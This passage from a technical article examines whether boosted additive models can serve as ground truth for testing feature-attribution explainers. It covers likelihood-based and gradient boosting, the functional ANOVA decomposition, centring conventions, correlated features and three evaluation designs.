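The four-row table from the previous section is already standardised, so λ should be 4 × 0.9/0.1 = 36. The first update for x_1 is then 12/(4 + 36) = 0.3, the same as in gradient boosting. This reduces the numerator to 10.8, so the next update is 10.8/40 = 0.27, which also matches. Both algorithms pick the same feature at each step because, with equal denominators, each picks the feature whose numerator has the largest absolute value. They therefore produce the same model at every step.

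Standardising matters more for the likelihood version than for gradient boosting. If someone recorded x_1 in units ten times smaller, its values would be ±10 and Σx² would be 400. Gradient boosting would still take a tenth of the least-squares fit in one step, but the likelihood version, with λ left at 36, would take 400/436 of it, or 92%.

Default settings can also make two algorithms give different results when they ought to agree. In an example by Mayr and colleagues on the body fat data, the linear version of GAMBoost ran with its default penalty, which was 71 for these 71 women. By De Bin's formula, that corresponds to ν = 0.5, five times the default in mboost. The program also reports coefficients for standardised features, so the coefficient for hip circumference is 5.6 per standard deviation, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 per unit of measurement in the earlier models of the same data.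 Anyone using these coefficients as the correct answer for an explainer has to convert them first.

The formula holds for base learners with a single coefficient. A spline has many coefficients, and λ shrinks wiggly shapes more than smooth ones, while ν shrinks all shapes by the same fraction. With squared error, the two algorithms are still the same if gradient boosting uses the same penalised spline and ν = 1.

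### Why they part for probabilities, counts and survival times

For losses other than squared error, the curvature depends on the current predictions, but gradient boosting always divides by Σx². The following table shows the size of the effect for a standardised feature when every row has the same prediction. The percentages give the size of each update relative to a full (unpenalised) scoring step.

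| Current prediction | Weight w | Gradient boosting, ν = 0.1 | Likelihood-based, λ = 9n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value, squared error | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Probability 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Probability 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Mean count 5 | 5 | 50% | 36% |
| Mean count 50 | 50 | 500% | 85% |

Gradient boosting and likelihood-based boosting hardly differ for probabilities, because a penalty this large outweighs the curvature. They differ greatly for large counts, where gradient boosting overshoots the target by a factor of five, while the likelihood version can never go beyond a full scoring step. This overshooting is probably why Schulte and Rügamer saw gradient boosting oscillate on Poisson data at some step lengths. Using the curvature doesn't guarantee convergence either. According to *Affine-invariant Cubic Newton with Weak Learners* (2026), theory for plain Newton boosting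 covers only strongly convex problems with small learning rates.

The selection rules also differ. Gradient boosting picks the feature whose line fits the gradient values best, while CoxBoost picks the feature expected to increase the penalised likelihood most. De Bin simulated survival times for 200 patients with two features that had a correlation of 0.7 and true coefficients of 2 and 3. He chose unusually large steps, with ν = 0.25 and the corresponding λ of 597, to make any difference easy to see.

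| Step | CoxBoost: x_1 | CoxBoost: x_2 | glmboost: x_1 | glmboost: x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.219 | 0 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.402 | 0.160 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.565 | 0.296 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.939 | 0.515 | 0.836 |

Both algorithms picked x_2 first. The numerator was 151.8 in each case, but CoxBoost divided it by 692.5 and glmboost by 796. At the second step the features were almost tied. CoxBoost chose x_1, which scored 25.39 on its criterion against 25.35 for x_2, while glmboost chose x_2, which gave it a slightly better fit.

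The disagreement looks smaller by step 10. CoxBoost's coefficients are 12 to 14% larger, but the ratio of the x_1 coefficient to the x_2 coefficient is 0.62 in both models, so CoxBoost is mostly further along a similar path. De Bin notes that the paths become more alike as the steps shrink, and the lymphoma results fit this. To make the paths identical, λ would have to change at every step and for every feature to cancel the changing curvature. The other way to match them is to replace gradient boosting's least-squares fit with a weighted one.

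### Two readable models of the same data

If both of De Bin's fits had stopped after two steps, x_1 would have a coefficient of 0.192 in the CoxBoost model and no effect in the glmboost model. An explainer that reported a small positive effect for x_1 would then be correct only for the CoxBoost model, even though both models can be read directly and were fitted to the same 200 patients.

On real data the difference can be larger. In *Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data*, Herrmann, Probst and colleagues (2020) ran both programs on 18 cancer datasets with roughly 80,000 to 103,000 molecular features each. CoxBoost kept 10 features on average and glmboost 22. This gap isn't due only to the algorithms, since glmboost could run for up to 1,000 steps and CoxBoost for only 100. The two were about equally poor at ranking patients by survival, with concordance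 scores of 0.55 and 0.54 (0.5 is chance), so predictive performance would be little help in deciding which set of effects to believe.

Researchers looking for biomarkers have reason to combine such models. Zobolas, George and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Prognostic Biomarker Discovery in Pancreatic Cancer Through Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection*, fitted nine kinds of survival model to 100 subsamples of the patients and ranked features by a vote among all the fits. A vote would be the wrong reference for testing an explainer, because the explainer queried only one model.

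## What can be read off an additive model exactly

The test's first premise was that anyone who has a boosted additive model knows its effects exactly. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) supports this, calling the plotted curves of an additive model "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. That is true, but different sums can give the same prediction. A statement about a model counts as exact here if it follows from the model's predictions alone, including predictions for invented rows, so that it holds however the model is written down.

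Differences along a curve can be read off exactly. In the body fat model with 45 steps, one more unit of knee breadth raises the prediction by 1.522, whatever the other measurements are. If feature j moves from a to b and the other features stay fixed, all the other terms cancel and the additive predictor changes by f_j(b) − f_j(a). Two queries to the model give this difference, so rewriting the model with other one-feature curves can't change it. The shape of each curve is therefore exact, and so is the statement that a feature has no effect if boosting never selected it.

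### The height of a curve

The height of a curve is not exact in this sense. The fifty-year-old house from the first section had a predicted price of 325,000 and a contribution of −15,000 from its age. If we add 15,000 to the age curve at every age and subtract 15,000 from the constant, the model still predicts the same price for every house, but the age curve now gives a fifty-year-old house a contribution of zero.

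The usual remedy is to centre each curve by subtracting its average over some set of rows and adding that average to the constant. The constant then equals the average additive predictor over those rows. Bühlmann and Hothorn define the additive version of their boosted model this way, averaging over the training data. But the curves they plot for the body fat data are not centred, so heights copied from that plot would differ from the centred ones by a constant for each feature.

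It matters which rows the average covers. Suppose the age curve is a straight line that falls by 300 a year:

| Rows used for centring | Constant | Floor area | Age, at fifty years | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | +40,000 | −15,000 | 325,000 |
| Houses with a mean age of 40 | 288,000 | +40,000 | −3,000 | 325,000 |
| Houses with a mean age of 60 | 282,000 | +40,000 | +3,000 | 325,000 |

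(The table leaves the floor area curve as it is to keep the arithmetic short.) Being fifty years old lowers the price relative to the first group of houses and raises it relative to the second. Both statements are correct because they use different comparison groups. If a researcher centres the curves on the training data and the explainer uses a different sample as its background, the contributions read from the curves and those from the explainer can differ even in sign.

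Instead of centring a categorical feature's effects on their average, people often set the effect of one reference category to zero. The effects of the other categories are then differences from it. If every feature is treated this way, the constant is the prediction for a row with the reference category in every feature.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Consider a model with two features that are each 0 or 1, and with log-odds of −4 + 2x_1 + 2x_2.

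| x_1 | x_2 | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Changing x_1 from 0 to 1 always adds exactly 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Its effect on the probability can't be given without a value for x_2, because the probability rises by 0.10 if x_2 is 0 and by 0.38 if x_2 is 1.

One could average over the rows, but the average depends on the data. With the same model, switching x_1 on raises the probability by 0.24 on average if x_2 is 1 in half of the rows, and by 0.13 if x_2 is 1 in a tenth of them. Only the direction of the effect carries over from log-odds to probability without further information, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability.

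On the probability scale this model even has an interaction. Starting from 0.018, two separate rises of 0.10 would lead to 0.22, but the model predicts 0.50 when both features are on. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how an interaction can fade in as the scale changes. They mix two functions of features between 0 and 1,

(1 − λ) · log(x_1x_2) + λ · x_1x_2

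At λ = 0 only log(x_1) + log(x_2) remains, so there is no interaction. For any larger λ there is an interaction, which keeps the same pattern and gets stronger as λ approaches 1.

### Main effects hidden in pairwise terms

So far each term has depended on one feature. The default EBM also has terms for pairs of features, and users of componentwise boosting can add them. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that a function no longer has a unique split into terms once the model may contain interactions. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give a short example:

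x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = −x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)

The two sides are the same function, but the main effect of x_1 rises on the left side and falls on the right. Centring doesn't solve this, because a whole curve moves between the terms, not just a constant.

The product x_1x_2 of two 0/1 features looks like a pure interaction, since it is 1 only when both features are 1. But if the features are independent and each is 1 half of the time, one can write it as

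x_1x_2 = 0.25 + 0.5(x_1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 − 0.5) + (x_1 − 0.5)(x_2 − 0.5)

| x_1 | x_2 | Constant | Main effect of x_1 | Main effect of x_2 | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The three terms after the constant have equal variance, so main effects account for two thirds of the variance of this function, which looks like a pure interaction. Lengerich and colleagues make the same point about "x_1 or x_2", which equals 1 when at least one feature is 1. It has the same two main effects, and its interaction is the one in the table with the signs reversed.

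This way of splitting a function is the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance). It gives to an interaction only what the main effects cannot express. For independent features the recipe is:

1. The constant f_0 is the average prediction.
2. The main effect f_j(x_j) is the average prediction among rows with that value of x_j, minus f_0.
3. The interaction f_jk(x_j, x_k) is the average prediction among rows with those two values, minus f_0, f_j and f_k.
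4. Terms for three or more features follow the same pattern.

In the example, the average of x_1x_2 is 0.25. Among rows with x_1 = 1 it is 0.5, so the main effect of x_1 at that value is +0.25. Every interaction produced this way averages zero over each of its features while the others stay fixed. This condition makes the split unique.

The recipe consists of averages, so the split depends on how the features are distributed. If both features are independent and each is 1 with probability q, the product becomes

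x_1x_2 = q² + q(x_1 − q) + q(x_2 − q) + (x_1 − q)(x_2 − q)

| Share of rows where each feature is 1 | Rise in the main effect when x_1 goes from 0 to 1 | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 5% |

The same function is therefore mostly interaction in one population and almost entirely main effects in another. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) addresses the case where an analyst has several plausible feature distributions, and therefore several decompositions.

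### Purifying a fitted model

Lengerich and colleagues also give an algorithm that brings a fitted tree-based model into this form without changing its predictions. A pairwise term in such a model is a table with one cell for each combination of bins. The algorithm subtracts each row's weighted mean from the cells in that row and adds it to the main effect of the feature that defines the rows. It then does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column has a weighted mean of zero. Finally, it moves the means of the main effects into the constant.

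For x_1x_2 with equal weights, the table has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The row means are 0 and 0.5, and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The column means are then −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which is the interaction found above. One pass is always enough with equal weights. Other weights can require more, but in the paper's experiments nearly all of the change came in the first pass.

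On real data, purification can considerably change how a model is interpreted. In a model of California house prices, the raw term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean, but the purified term did not. Lengerich and colleagues also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a risk score that guides bail decisions in the United States. Purification changed the main effects substantially, and the strength of these effects depended on the distribution used as weights.

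The EBM's fitting procedure estimates main effects first and fits the pairwise terms only to what is left, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly moved the curve for age but noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions. A reference without pairwise terms avoids the problem, but a researcher who wants to include them should purify the reference and state the weights.

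### Correlated features and competing rules

When features are correlated, people use the name "functional ANOVA" for several decompositions, which differ even for f = x_1 + x_2. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Then the average of x_2 among rows with a given x_1 is 0.5x_1.

The four-step recipe gives main effects of 1.5x_1 and 1.5x_2, because each feature gets credit for the information it carries about the other. Their sum is too large, so the recipe corrects it by adding an interaction of −0.5(x_1 + x_2), even though the model is a plain sum of two lines. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, call such terms redundant interactions because they come from information the features share, and distinguish them from synergistic interactions. They prove that whenever features correlate, some additive models have interactions under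 this recipe.

A second rule requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. An interaction between x_1 and x_2, for instance, must be uncorrelated with any curve in x_1 alone. Under this rule, x_1 + x_2 stays as it is, with no interaction. The rule already appears in Stone (1994), and Hooker (2007) recast it as an optimisation problem. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the resulting split is unique if no group of features determines another and the dependence between them is not degenerate. It also proves that the split agrees with the four-step recipe for every function only if the features are independent. For continuous features in a bounded box, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit form of the split, provided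 the data density stays above some positive level throughout the box.

In practice, Park and colleagues use a third rule, which averages over each feature separately, as if the features were independent. This is easy to compute and also leaves a sum of curves unchanged. For a strictly additive model, the second and third rules both return the centred curves, so there is a good case for using those curves as the reference. An explainer that follows the first rule will return something else. The section after next covers which explainers follow it.

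### How important is a curve?

People often want a single number to summarise a whole curve. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, list several measures in use, including the mean absolute value of the centred curve over the rows of the data and the curve's variance. Another option is the range, the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points.

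These measures can each put a different feature first. Suppose a house price model contains three yes/no features:

| Feature | Share of houses | Added to the price | Range | Standard deviation | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea view | 1% | 80,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Pool | 10% | 40,000 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 7,200 |
| Garage | 50% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

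The sea view is the most important feature by range, the pool by variance and the garage by mean absolute value. (The standard deviation gives the same ranking as the variance because it is the variance's square root.) These rankings differ even though the model is known exactly. The range measures how much a feature can matter, and the mean absolute value measures how much it matters for a typical house. Variance lies between the two because squaring gives large deviations more weight. If an explainer's ranking differs from the reference ranking, the first thing to check is whether both used the same measure.

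If the features are independent, the variances of the curves add up to the variance of the additive predictor, and each curve's share of the total is its Sobol index. This no longer holds when features are correlated. For example, if f = x_1 − x_2 and both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, each curve has a variance of 1, but the additive predictor has a variance of only 0.2 because the two contributions nearly cancel in most rows. Il Idrissi and colleagues split each term's contribution into a structural part, which is its own variance, and a correlative part, which is its covariance with the other terms. In the example, these are 1 and −0.9 for each feature. Whether x_1 is important in this model therefore depends on whether one counts only the structural part, 1, or the sum of both parts, 0.1.

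### Values and rows that never occur

A fitted curve also has values where there are no data. If the oldest house in the table is 120 years old, the model will still predict a price for one that is 300 years old. A boosted line keeps going in the same direction, while a curve built from stumps stays flat beyond its last threshold. The curve still describes the model exactly there, but its shape may reflect little more than the choice of base learner. Radenovic and colleagues found that the curves of neural additive models, which use a small neural network for each feature, often diverged between training runs on the same data, especially where data were sparse. Empty regions don't affect the variance or the mean absolute value, since they contain no rows, but they can dominate the range, so a reported range should include the interval of feature values it covers.

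Features that are functions of one another raise a harder problem. Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, so that x_1 = x_2 in every row. The models 2x_1, x_1 + x_2 and 2x_2 make the same prediction for every row that can occur. Zhang and colleagues note that the data give no basis for choosing between the two features. In componentwise boosting, the two features would tie at every step, and if the software breaks ties by column order, the first of the two columns gets the entire effect.

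The three models are still different formulas, because they predict 2, 1 and 0 for an invented row with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0. The curves of a fitted additive model are therefore exact if and only if one may query the model on impossible rows like this one.

The same ambiguity can arise without duplicates. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, consider two 0/1 features that are never both 1. Only three combinations occur, and a constant plus two main effects can match any three predictions, so an interaction term adds nothing detectable in the data. They prefer the simpler version, without the interaction, but say that this is a choice and that the ambiguity comes from which combinations exist, not from their method.

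### What has to be fixed first

| Statement about a fitted model | What it needs before it is exact |
|---|---|
| Moving feature j from a to b changes the additive predictor by this amount | Nothing, if the model has only one-feature terms |
| A feature that no term uses has no effect | Nothing |
| Age contributes −3,000 to this prediction | The rows over which the age curve averages zero |
| x_1 raises the probability by 0.10 | The values of the other features, or a distribution to average over |
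| x_1 has this main effect in a model with pairwise terms | A feature distribution and, under correlation, a rule for the split |
| The garage matters more than the sea view | A measure of importance, and the rows or interval it covers |

The first premise holds fully only for the first two rows, which cover the shape of every curve in a model without pairwise terms. A test that compares differences along curves needs no further convention, but one that compares single attributions has to use the same scale and centring rows for the model and the explainer.

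## The model's effects and the effects behind the data

When boosting stops after step 11 in the four-row example, x_2 has no effect in the model but an effect of 1 in the rule behind the data. An explainer that reports zero for x_2 describes the model correctly but not the rule, so whether it passes a test depends on which of the two it was meant to describe.

The *model truth* is the set of effects a fitted model uses to predict. The *data truth* is the set of effects in the process that generated the data. We can read the model truth off an additive model, given the conventions from the last section, but we know the data truth only when the outcomes are simulated.

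People can reasonably want to know either the model's effects or the effects behind the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model did with the application, with a biologist, who wants to know which genes drive the response to a drug and doesn't care about any particular model. To imitate the biologist's problem, they took real gene activity data from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined the drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes with two versions of SHAP. The first gives no credit to genes that the lasso leaves out, while the second spreads credit to correlated genes. The second version found more of the 40 genes, so it came closer to the effects behind the data by being less faithful to the model.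 On real loan data the first version did better. Changing the features it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the second version ranked highest.

Some methods can only estimate the effects behind the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents one that estimates attributions from the data and a record of the model's predictions, without querying the model. Scoring such a method against the model's own curves would penalise it for failing to match effects it isn't meant to estimate.

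### Stopping early and stopping late

In the four-row table, more steps bring both coefficients closer to the data truth, but only because the outcomes contain no noise. With real outcomes, stopping early leaves the effects shrunken, while stopping late means the model has fitted noise. Boosting with cubic smoothing splines, a very flexible kind of smooth curve, is an extreme case. Schulte and Rügamer prove that its predictions converge to the training outcomes, including the noise. Even then, the model's curves describe exactly how it predicts.

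Penalised splines drift towards the unpenalised fit instead, as the Covid-19 map showed. Schulte and Rügamer prove that, for the variant that updates all coefficients together, stopping early does not amount to choosing the smoothness penalty of an ordinary spline fit. Each step solves a penalised problem, but the penalty changes from step to step and generally differs from the spline's own.

How quickly boosting approaches its endpoint depends on the correlations between the features. For squared error with lines, Schulte and Rügamer show that each step multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most

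1 − (ν(2 − ν)/p) · (λ_min/λ_max)

where p is the number of features and λ_min and λ_max are the smallest non-zero and the largest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix (for standardised features). The ratio of the two is 1 for uncorrelated features and falls towards 0 as correlations grow. With ten uncorrelated features and ν = 0.1, the excess loss is certain to halve within about 36 steps. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee stretches to about 3,300 steps. These are worst cases, but they show why a model of highly correlated features can still be far from its endpoint after several hundred steps.

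For counts, boosting may never converge. The convergence proof requires a step length ν small enough for the curvature of the loss, and ν ≤ 1/w in every row is enough, where w is the curvature weight from two sections earlier. For yes/no outcomes, w never exceeds 0.25, so any step length up to 1 is safe. For counts, w is the predicted count, so the usual ν of 0.1 is safe only up to a predicted count of 10, and a predicted count of 50 calls for 0.02. This explains why some of Schulte and Rügamer's Poisson fits never converged.

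### How one feature takes over another's effect

Correlation can also move an effect to the wrong feature. Suppose the price of a house depends on floor area and garden size, which are uncorrelated and each have a coefficient of 1 in standardised units. Plot size has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with both. There is no noise, and we boost lines with ν = 0.1.

At the start, the slope of a line in plot size is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because plot size carries information about both real causes. The slopes for floor area and garden size are only 1. Boosting therefore begins with the one feature that has no effect:

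| | Floor area | Garden size | Plot size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient after 6 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Coefficient after 49 steps | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Data truth | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Steps 7 to 49 all update the coefficient of either floor area or garden size, and step 50 is the first to reduce the coefficient of plot size. By step 49 the model already explains 95% of the variance in price, so it is hard to tell from its accuracy that a third of its effects belong to a feature with no real effect on price.

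Ehrlinger and Ishwaran (2012), in *Characterizing L2Boosting*, worked out how long this goes on. Let boosting start with feature k, let R be the correlation between k and another feature j, and let d be the initial slope of j divided by that of k. If d is larger than R, boosting stays with k for m steps before j overtakes it, where m is the largest whole number that satisfies

(1 − ν)^(m−1) ≥ (d − R)/(1 − R)

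In the four-row table, R is 0 and d is 1/3, which gives the eleven steps found there by hand. For plot size and floor area, R is 0.6 and d is 1/1.2, which gives six steps. If plot size had a correlation of 0.7 with both causes, boosting would select it in each of the first 29 steps.

When d equals R, feature j never overtakes k, however long boosting continues with k. Only a third feature entering the model can change this. Ehrlinger and Ishwaran call this case the repressible condition and point out that an informative feature close to it can stay out of the model for a long time.

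*Extending Statistical Boosting* reports that componentwise boosting typically selects only one of several highly correlated features. The review also describes a variant by Tutz and Ulbricht that updates correlated features as a block and pushes their coefficients towards each other. Depending on the algorithm, the same data can therefore produce a model in which one feature has the whole effect or a model in which several features share it.

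### Removing features that should not be there

Boosting also selects features that fit the noise by chance. *Probing for sparse and fast variable selection with model-based boosting* measures how often this happens in twelve simulated settings with 100 to 1,000 features, of which 5 or 20 had a real effect. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. When boosting was stopped at a point chosen by resampling, more than half of the selected features had no real effect in most settings. Some of these were presumably selected because they were correlated with a feature that did, as plot size was.

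The sources disagree about where the problem is worst. The earlier review stressed tables with very many features, while *Stability selection for component-wise gradient boosting in multiple dimensions* (2016) points to tables with few features and many rows. Boosting overfits slowly on such tables, so the prediction error hardly rises while the model keeps adding features with tiny effects.

One remedy, called probing, adds a shuffled copy of every feature to the table and stops as soon as boosting selects a copy. Shuffling breaks any link with the outcome, so by then the best available step is no better than chance. On data about vitamin production in 71 bacterial samples, probing reduced the number of selected genes from 50 to 10, out of 4,088. But stopping this early shrinks the model's estimates of the real effects more.

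*Deselection of Base-Learners for Statistical Boosting* avoids much of that extra shrinkage by removing weak features after the fit:

1. Boost as usual and choose the stopping iteration by cross-validation.
2. For each feature, add up how much the training loss fell in the steps that selected it.
3. Remove every feature responsible for less than 1% of the total fall.
4. Boost again with the remaining features, for the same number of steps.

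In an example with 500 rows and 50 features, six of them real, ordinary boosting ran for 1,004 steps and selected 23 features. After the removal step, only the six real ones remained. In larger simulations, the procedure removed nearly all false selections and occasionally a real one. Predictions stayed about as good or improved slightly for linear, smooth and yes/no models. The 1% threshold is less suitable when the signal is weak or when many features each contribute a little, because real effects then fall below it too.

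In a study using real data on the quality of life of 3,522 kidney patients, removal cut the average number of features in the model for the mean score from 26 to 13 and made predictions slightly worse. The one-standard-error rule kept only 8 features and gave clearly worse predictions. A researcher who uses the procedure to build a test model has to take the curves from the second fit, because the remaining features can absorb effects that the removed ones had in the first.

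### Equally accurate models with contradictory curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of algorithm matters for generalized additive models (GAMs). They trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets with yes/no outcomes and 457 to 284,807 rows, repeating each fit five times with different splits of the data. They scored accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

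Four of the algorithms had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%: the EBM, XGBoost with two-leaf trees, smoothing splines, and FLAM, a lasso-like method that favours flat curves with a few jumps. Their curves could still contradict each other. When the models predicted which of 6,172 defendants in Florida would reoffend, the spline model showed risk rising strongly with length of stay, while FLAM showed no effect. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.2%.

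The study also included a sparse EBM that always updates the best feature, so of the models compared it is the most similar to componentwise boosting. It had an AUC of 74.5% and showed almost no effect of race, although the spline model showed a strong one on the same records. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can hide a racial effect by capturing it through correlated features such as postcode. This is the plot-size problem with more serious consequences, because a reader of the curves could conclude that race plays no role.

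Sparse models can also do badly for small groups, since a feature that improves predictions for only a few people hardly reduces the total loss. On census data used to predict income, the sparse EBM had a 5% higher loss than the ordinary one overall, but a 19% higher loss for the 271 people in the race category "Other". On the Florida records, its loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants and 2% lower for Native American defendants, but those groups had only 31 and 11 members, too few to conclude much.

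Smooth curves can miss sharp jumps. In data on intensive care patients, missing values of a blood oxygen measure had been replaced with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM and FLAM showed the drop, while the spline model spread it over the range from 300 to 600. The drop is a real pattern in the table, but it results from how the missing values were filled in and isn't evidence about the effect of oxygen.

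An additive model is thus an unreliable guide to the effects behind the data, even when it predicts as well as any other model. This is a problem for a test of explanation methods only if the test treats the model's effects as those behind the data.

### Three test designs

There are three ways to use a boosted additive model in a test of explainers:

| Design | What the explainer explains | What the result is compared with | Possible causes of a mismatch |
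|---|---|---|---|
| A | The boosted model itself | Its own curves | The explainer, or a different definition of "effect" |
| B | A black box trained on outcomes simulated from the boosted model | The boosted model's curves | Those in A, or the black box |
| C | A black box trained on the real outcomes | The boosted model's curves | Those in B, or the boosted model |

**Design A** checks explanations only against the fitted model's own effects, so it remains valid even if boosting shrinks effects or selects irrelevant features. If the model of house prices gives plot size a coefficient of 0.56, the correct slope to report is 0.56.

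**Design B** uses the boosted model as the data truth for a second model. The researcher fits a boosted model to a real table, keeps the features, and replaces each row's outcome with one generated from the boosted model. A new price is the model's prediction plus random noise, and a new yes/no outcome is a random draw with the predicted probability. The researcher then trains a black box on the new table and runs the explainer on the black box. The features keep their real correlations and odd distributions, which invented features often lack.

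Chang and colleagues used the same kind of simulation to compare additive models. They took the features of six real datasets and generated outcomes from five kinds of additive model, which gave thirty tables with known curves. Each algorithm was best at recovering curves it had generated itself. Tree-based models, for instance, put a jump in the blood pressure curve where the generating spline was smooth. For each algorithm and dataset, they recorded the worst result over the five generators, on a scale where 0 is the worst algorithm and 100 the best. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52 and the sparse EBM 23.

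Design B has the same bias. A tree-based black box will recover the staircase curves of boosted stumps more easily than the smooth curves of boosted splines. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with several kinds of base learner, or the result may depend on a lucky match between the generator and the black box.

**Design C** is the easiest to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it keeps the real outcomes, and nobody knows the true effects behind them. The boosted model's curves are one of several plausible accounts of those effects.

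### The blame problem

When an explanation of a black box doesn't match the expected effects, either the explainer or the black box may be wrong. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. The house price model in the first section, which relied on the number of rooms, was an invented example. The paper gives an actual example from a simulated dataset with several clusters of points, where only certain features matter in each cluster. In one cluster the horizontal position is supposed to be irrelevant, but the nearest decision boundary of a neural network trained on the data depended on it.

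Akhavan Rahnama reviews five families of evaluation methods and finds the blame problem in all of them except tests on interpretable models, which correspond to design A. *AttributionLab* (2023) stresses that even 100% accuracy does not remove the problem. It proposes designing the network as well as the data, so that the network's workings are known. This brings the test closer to design A, and the paper concedes that results on hand-designed networks alone may be biased.

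In design B, however, the researcher can measure the black box's own error by comparing its predictions with the generating function f, a program that returns the noise-free answer for any row, real or invented. Ordinary accuracy compares predictions with noisy outcomes, so even a perfect model has some error.

The researcher can also run the explainer on f itself and split the mismatch in two:

(explanation of the black box − true effect) = (explanation of the black box − explanation of f) + (explanation of f − true effect)

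The last bracket is the result of design A. The bracket before it is the part of the error that arises because the black box differs from f. Suppose that in f the price falls by 15,000 between a new house and a fifty-year-old one. The explainer gives a fall of 14,500 when applied to f and 11,000 when applied to the black box. The total error is 4,000, of which 500 occurs even when the explainer is applied to f.

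Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) analyzed partial dependence and ALE this way in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. They used formulas instead of boosted models as the generating functions, but the logic is the same. They applied each method to the true function on 10,000 fresh rows to get a reference curve, trained models on 30 independent datasets, and compared the models' curves with the reference.

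One of their functions was x_1 + x_2²/2 + x_1x_2, where x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.9. With 1,250 training rows, the partial dependence curve for x_1 had a mean squared error of 0.005 for a well-tuned GAM with pairwise terms and 0.28 for well-tuned XGBoost. The explainer and the reference curve were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the models.

But the black box isn't solely responsible for the error either. For the same XGBoost models, the ALE curve for x_1 had an error of only 0.016 relative to its own reference. This is probably because partial dependence, unlike ALE, queries combinations such as a high x_1 with a low x_2, for which the trees had almost no training data. A black box can therefore be accurate on real rows and still produce a poor partial dependence curve. To judge it fairly, the researcher should compare it with f on the rows that the explainer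 queries, which design B makes possible.

Some of the mismatch is also due to chance. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) treats the explanation of a fitted model as an estimate of the explanation of the true function, and separates the variation between refits from the error of computing the explanation on a limited sample. Heiß and colleagues measured both for well-tuned XGBoost on a standard test function. For a feature with an interaction, refitting accounted for 0.0209 of the 0.0217 total variance in partial dependence, but only 0.0229 of 0.0337 in ALE. In design B, a researcher can simulate as many sets of outcomes as computing time allows, retrain the black box on each, and average out this variation. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as interactions that the black box learns but f doesn't have.

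None of this works in design C, where f is unknown. A researcher can at best fit several additive models of similar accuracy and see how much their curves differ. If the explanation of the black box falls within that range, a mismatch with any one model means little. An explanation outside the range may mean that the black box found an interaction or that the explainer is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence, because the black box and the boosted model can both rely on the same feature that is only correlated with one in f.

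In the house price example, design C could even score a wrong explanation above a correct one. A black box that used only floor area and garden size would match the market, and a correct explainer would show the effects of those two features. But if the explainer were scored against a boosted model stopped after six steps, which uses only plot size, every effect would be marked wrong.

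## What each explanation method should return on an additive model

The second premise was that a correct explainer must return the model's own effects. For an additive model, one can check this algebraically by applying each method's definition directly to the sum of curves.

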